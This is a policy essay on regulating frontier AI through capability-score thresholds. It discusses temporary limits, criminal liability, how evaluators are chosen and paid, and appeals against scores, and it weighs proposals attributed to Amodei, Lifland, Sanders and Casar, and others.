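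Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some respondents were friendlier but wanted more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. Lifland also wants the government to have the power to block models, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland accepts the power anyway because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

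Amodei agrees that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". Karpf (2026) had raised a related problem in September, after an earlier essay by Amodei. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a stake in every choice about burdens and thresholds. Its proposals may still be good, but Congress has to judge them without relying on the company's intentions.

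Amodei also argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from such claims. Mowshowitz agrees, but both doubt that liability alone is enough. Under this rule, a developer whose model scored 78 and escaped the trigger could still have to compensate victims if it had ignored warning signs. The public would bear the loss if the developer had been careful, or if the damage was more than the company could pay.

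### Duties that last only as long as the doubt

A temporary duty divides the uncertainty between the developer and the state. The developer accepts some limits before anyone has proved that its model is above the threshold, and the state has to complete a better test within a fixed time or lift the limits.

Amodei's speed limit is a duty of this kind. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. The limit would apply without proof that the model was dangerous, and it would end by itself unless a qualified agency extended it. But someone would still have to decide whether the model's capabilities were significantly greater. If they used a composite score to decide, errors in both the old and the new model's scores would matter. A developer could also avoid the limit by releasing several improvements, each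 too small to count.

Lifland avoids this difficulty by generously assuming that the wait applies to every improvement. The 60-to-90-day wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively.

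For a borderline composite score, the temporary duties could be much lighter. The developer might keep its strictest safeguards on, save usage records and withhold the weights, but continue selling access. METR's usual set of about 1,000 runs typically takes at least one to two weeks, so 45 days should allow a retest with new questions, another harness and different scorers, provided the testers have prepared them in advance.

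The law also has to specify what happens if the retest is late. If the limits lapse, the developer benefits from delaying the testers' access. If they continue until the test is finished, the developer stays restricted even when the testers cause the delay. Each side would bear the consequences of its own delays if the clock stopped whenever the developer withheld access and the limits were lifted when the state missed its deadline.

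People disagree about how long a halt to AI development would last. Grace thinks there would be little risk of it lasting an extremely long time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite, because current progress depends on investment, and investors who lose confidence may not come back. That argument concerns a general pause and is much weaker against a 45-day limit on one model, when the developer can still earn money from that model and other companies continue their work.

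Some consequences, such as the destruction of a model, can't be temporary. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. If the score behind a destruction order later proved wrong, the developer would have lost a model that may have taken months to train. An agency could seal the weights until all appeals had ended, but Westover warns that AI companies' security is weak, and a thief could take a model its developer never released.

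### Proof of a crime

A duty to report can rest on weak evidence, because an unnecessary report uses some staff time but takes nothing away from users. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, whatever its score. By contrast, Sanders and Casar's bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and American law requires proof of every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

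If one element of the offence were that the model's true score is 80 or more, the prosecutor would have to defend the whole error budget to a jury. The defence could bring its own expert, rerun the test with another harness and point to every answer on which the markers disagreed. A measured score of 82 would almost certainly not be enough. The law could not solve this by presuming guilt from the score and making the defendant disprove it, because the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element.

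Criminal law must also give people fair notice of what it forbids. Even with a published threshold of 80, a developer can't know its model's score until the model exists, and the official score may differ from the developer's own. According to its summary, the bill bans developing a superintelligent system as well as deploying one. If a composite score defined such a system, a developer could commit the offence before anyone could run the test.

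Legislators could avoid most of this by making it a crime to disobey an order. A score above the line would lead to a written order to stop using the model, and the developer could be prosecuted only if it knew about the order and kept using the model. A jury can decide those facts without estimating the model's true score. On its own, this rule would let a company build a dangerous system without criminal risk until the order arrived. Separate offences for skipping required tests or falsifying their results would close much of that gap, and they also depend on conduct that a court can establish.

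Schuett and colleagues' distinction between rules and principles fits the same division. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding rules later. They assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. A large company can probably budget for an unclear duty to test thoroughly, but an engineer can't prepare for an unclear definition of a crime in the same way.

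### Choosing and paying the scorer

The scorer will decide many of the borderline cases, so the choice of scorer affects who bears the uncertainty. An agency that both enforces a ban and scores the models has a stake in the results. The board of experts in Sanders and Casar's plan would give independent scientific advice, but the summary doesn't say the board could overrule the agency. A separate testing body would have less reason to want a particular score if its members served fixed terms and the agency couldn't dismiss them over a result.

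Amodei would let government agencies, or outside organisations they license, do the testing. The Anthropic draft relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim reports that these evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

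According to Bot Mutiny, the draft would also let companies pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule prevents a bonus for a low score, but an evaluator may still hope for next year's contract. Suppose five licensed testers differ in how high they score, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer learns which one tends to score lowest. Always hiring that tester would lower the developer's score by about 3.5 points on average compared with choosing at random. Developers could instead pay a fee into a common fund and the regulator could assign testers by lot, so that developers would still pay for testing but wouldn't choose the tester.

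Evaluators inside a company can see failed experiments and unreleased tools that a visiting tester would miss. But they may also grow friendly with the people they assess, so a law could limit how long they stay and bar them from joining the company soon afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. An employee may be the only person who knows that the company's official test used a deliberately weak harness.

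The testing body should publish its method before it tests a model, but it also needs to be able to improve the method. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want policymakers to be able to change the measure as well as the number. Hashim criticises the Anthropic draft because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. As a compromise, the testing body could number each version of its method and apply changes only to models that enter testing after a stated date. Developers would then know the rules for each test, and nobody could change the harness after seeing a score.

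### Appeals in both directions

A developer can challenge a score only if it knows how the testers reached it. The testing body should give the developer the domain scores, the interval and the harness settings, and explain every disputed judgment that could have changed the outcome. It should also answer contrary evidence. In the Superfund cases, the D.C. Circuit cancelled a listing because the EPA had not addressed diagrams in its own sources.

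If only developers can appeal, appeals will bias the scores. Suppose markers wrongly accept 20 of 1,000 answers and wrongly reject another 20, so that the mistakes cancel. A developer that wants a low score will challenge only the 20 wrongly accepted answers. If it wins every challenge, its score will end up 2 percentage points too low.

Somebody therefore needs to be able to appeal against a score that is too low. Federal courts usually hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, which would be hard for a member of the public who fears a model. A statute could create a public advocate with access to the full test record and the power to demand a second scoring. The advocate would also give the court evidence about the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use, which Calvin finds missing from the draft.

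How far a court should defer to the testing body depends on what the parties dispute. Whether saved notes count as memory is a question about what the statute means. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide such questions themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A judge can also check the record to see whether the testers used the published token budget. But deciding whether an essay deserved a 4 or a 3 takes expertise, and judges aren't trained to mark essays.

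Under the Anthropic draft, the court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This protects developers from a biased agency, but it gives much of the scorer's discretion to a judge who has to choose between rival experts, perhaps within weeks. For temporary safeguards, a court could check only whether the testers followed their method and gave sensible reasons. Before a lasting ban, it should be able to order an independent retest. There should be no deference in a criminal trial, because the evidence itself has to convince the jury, and the defence would need to see the questions, the answers and the marks.
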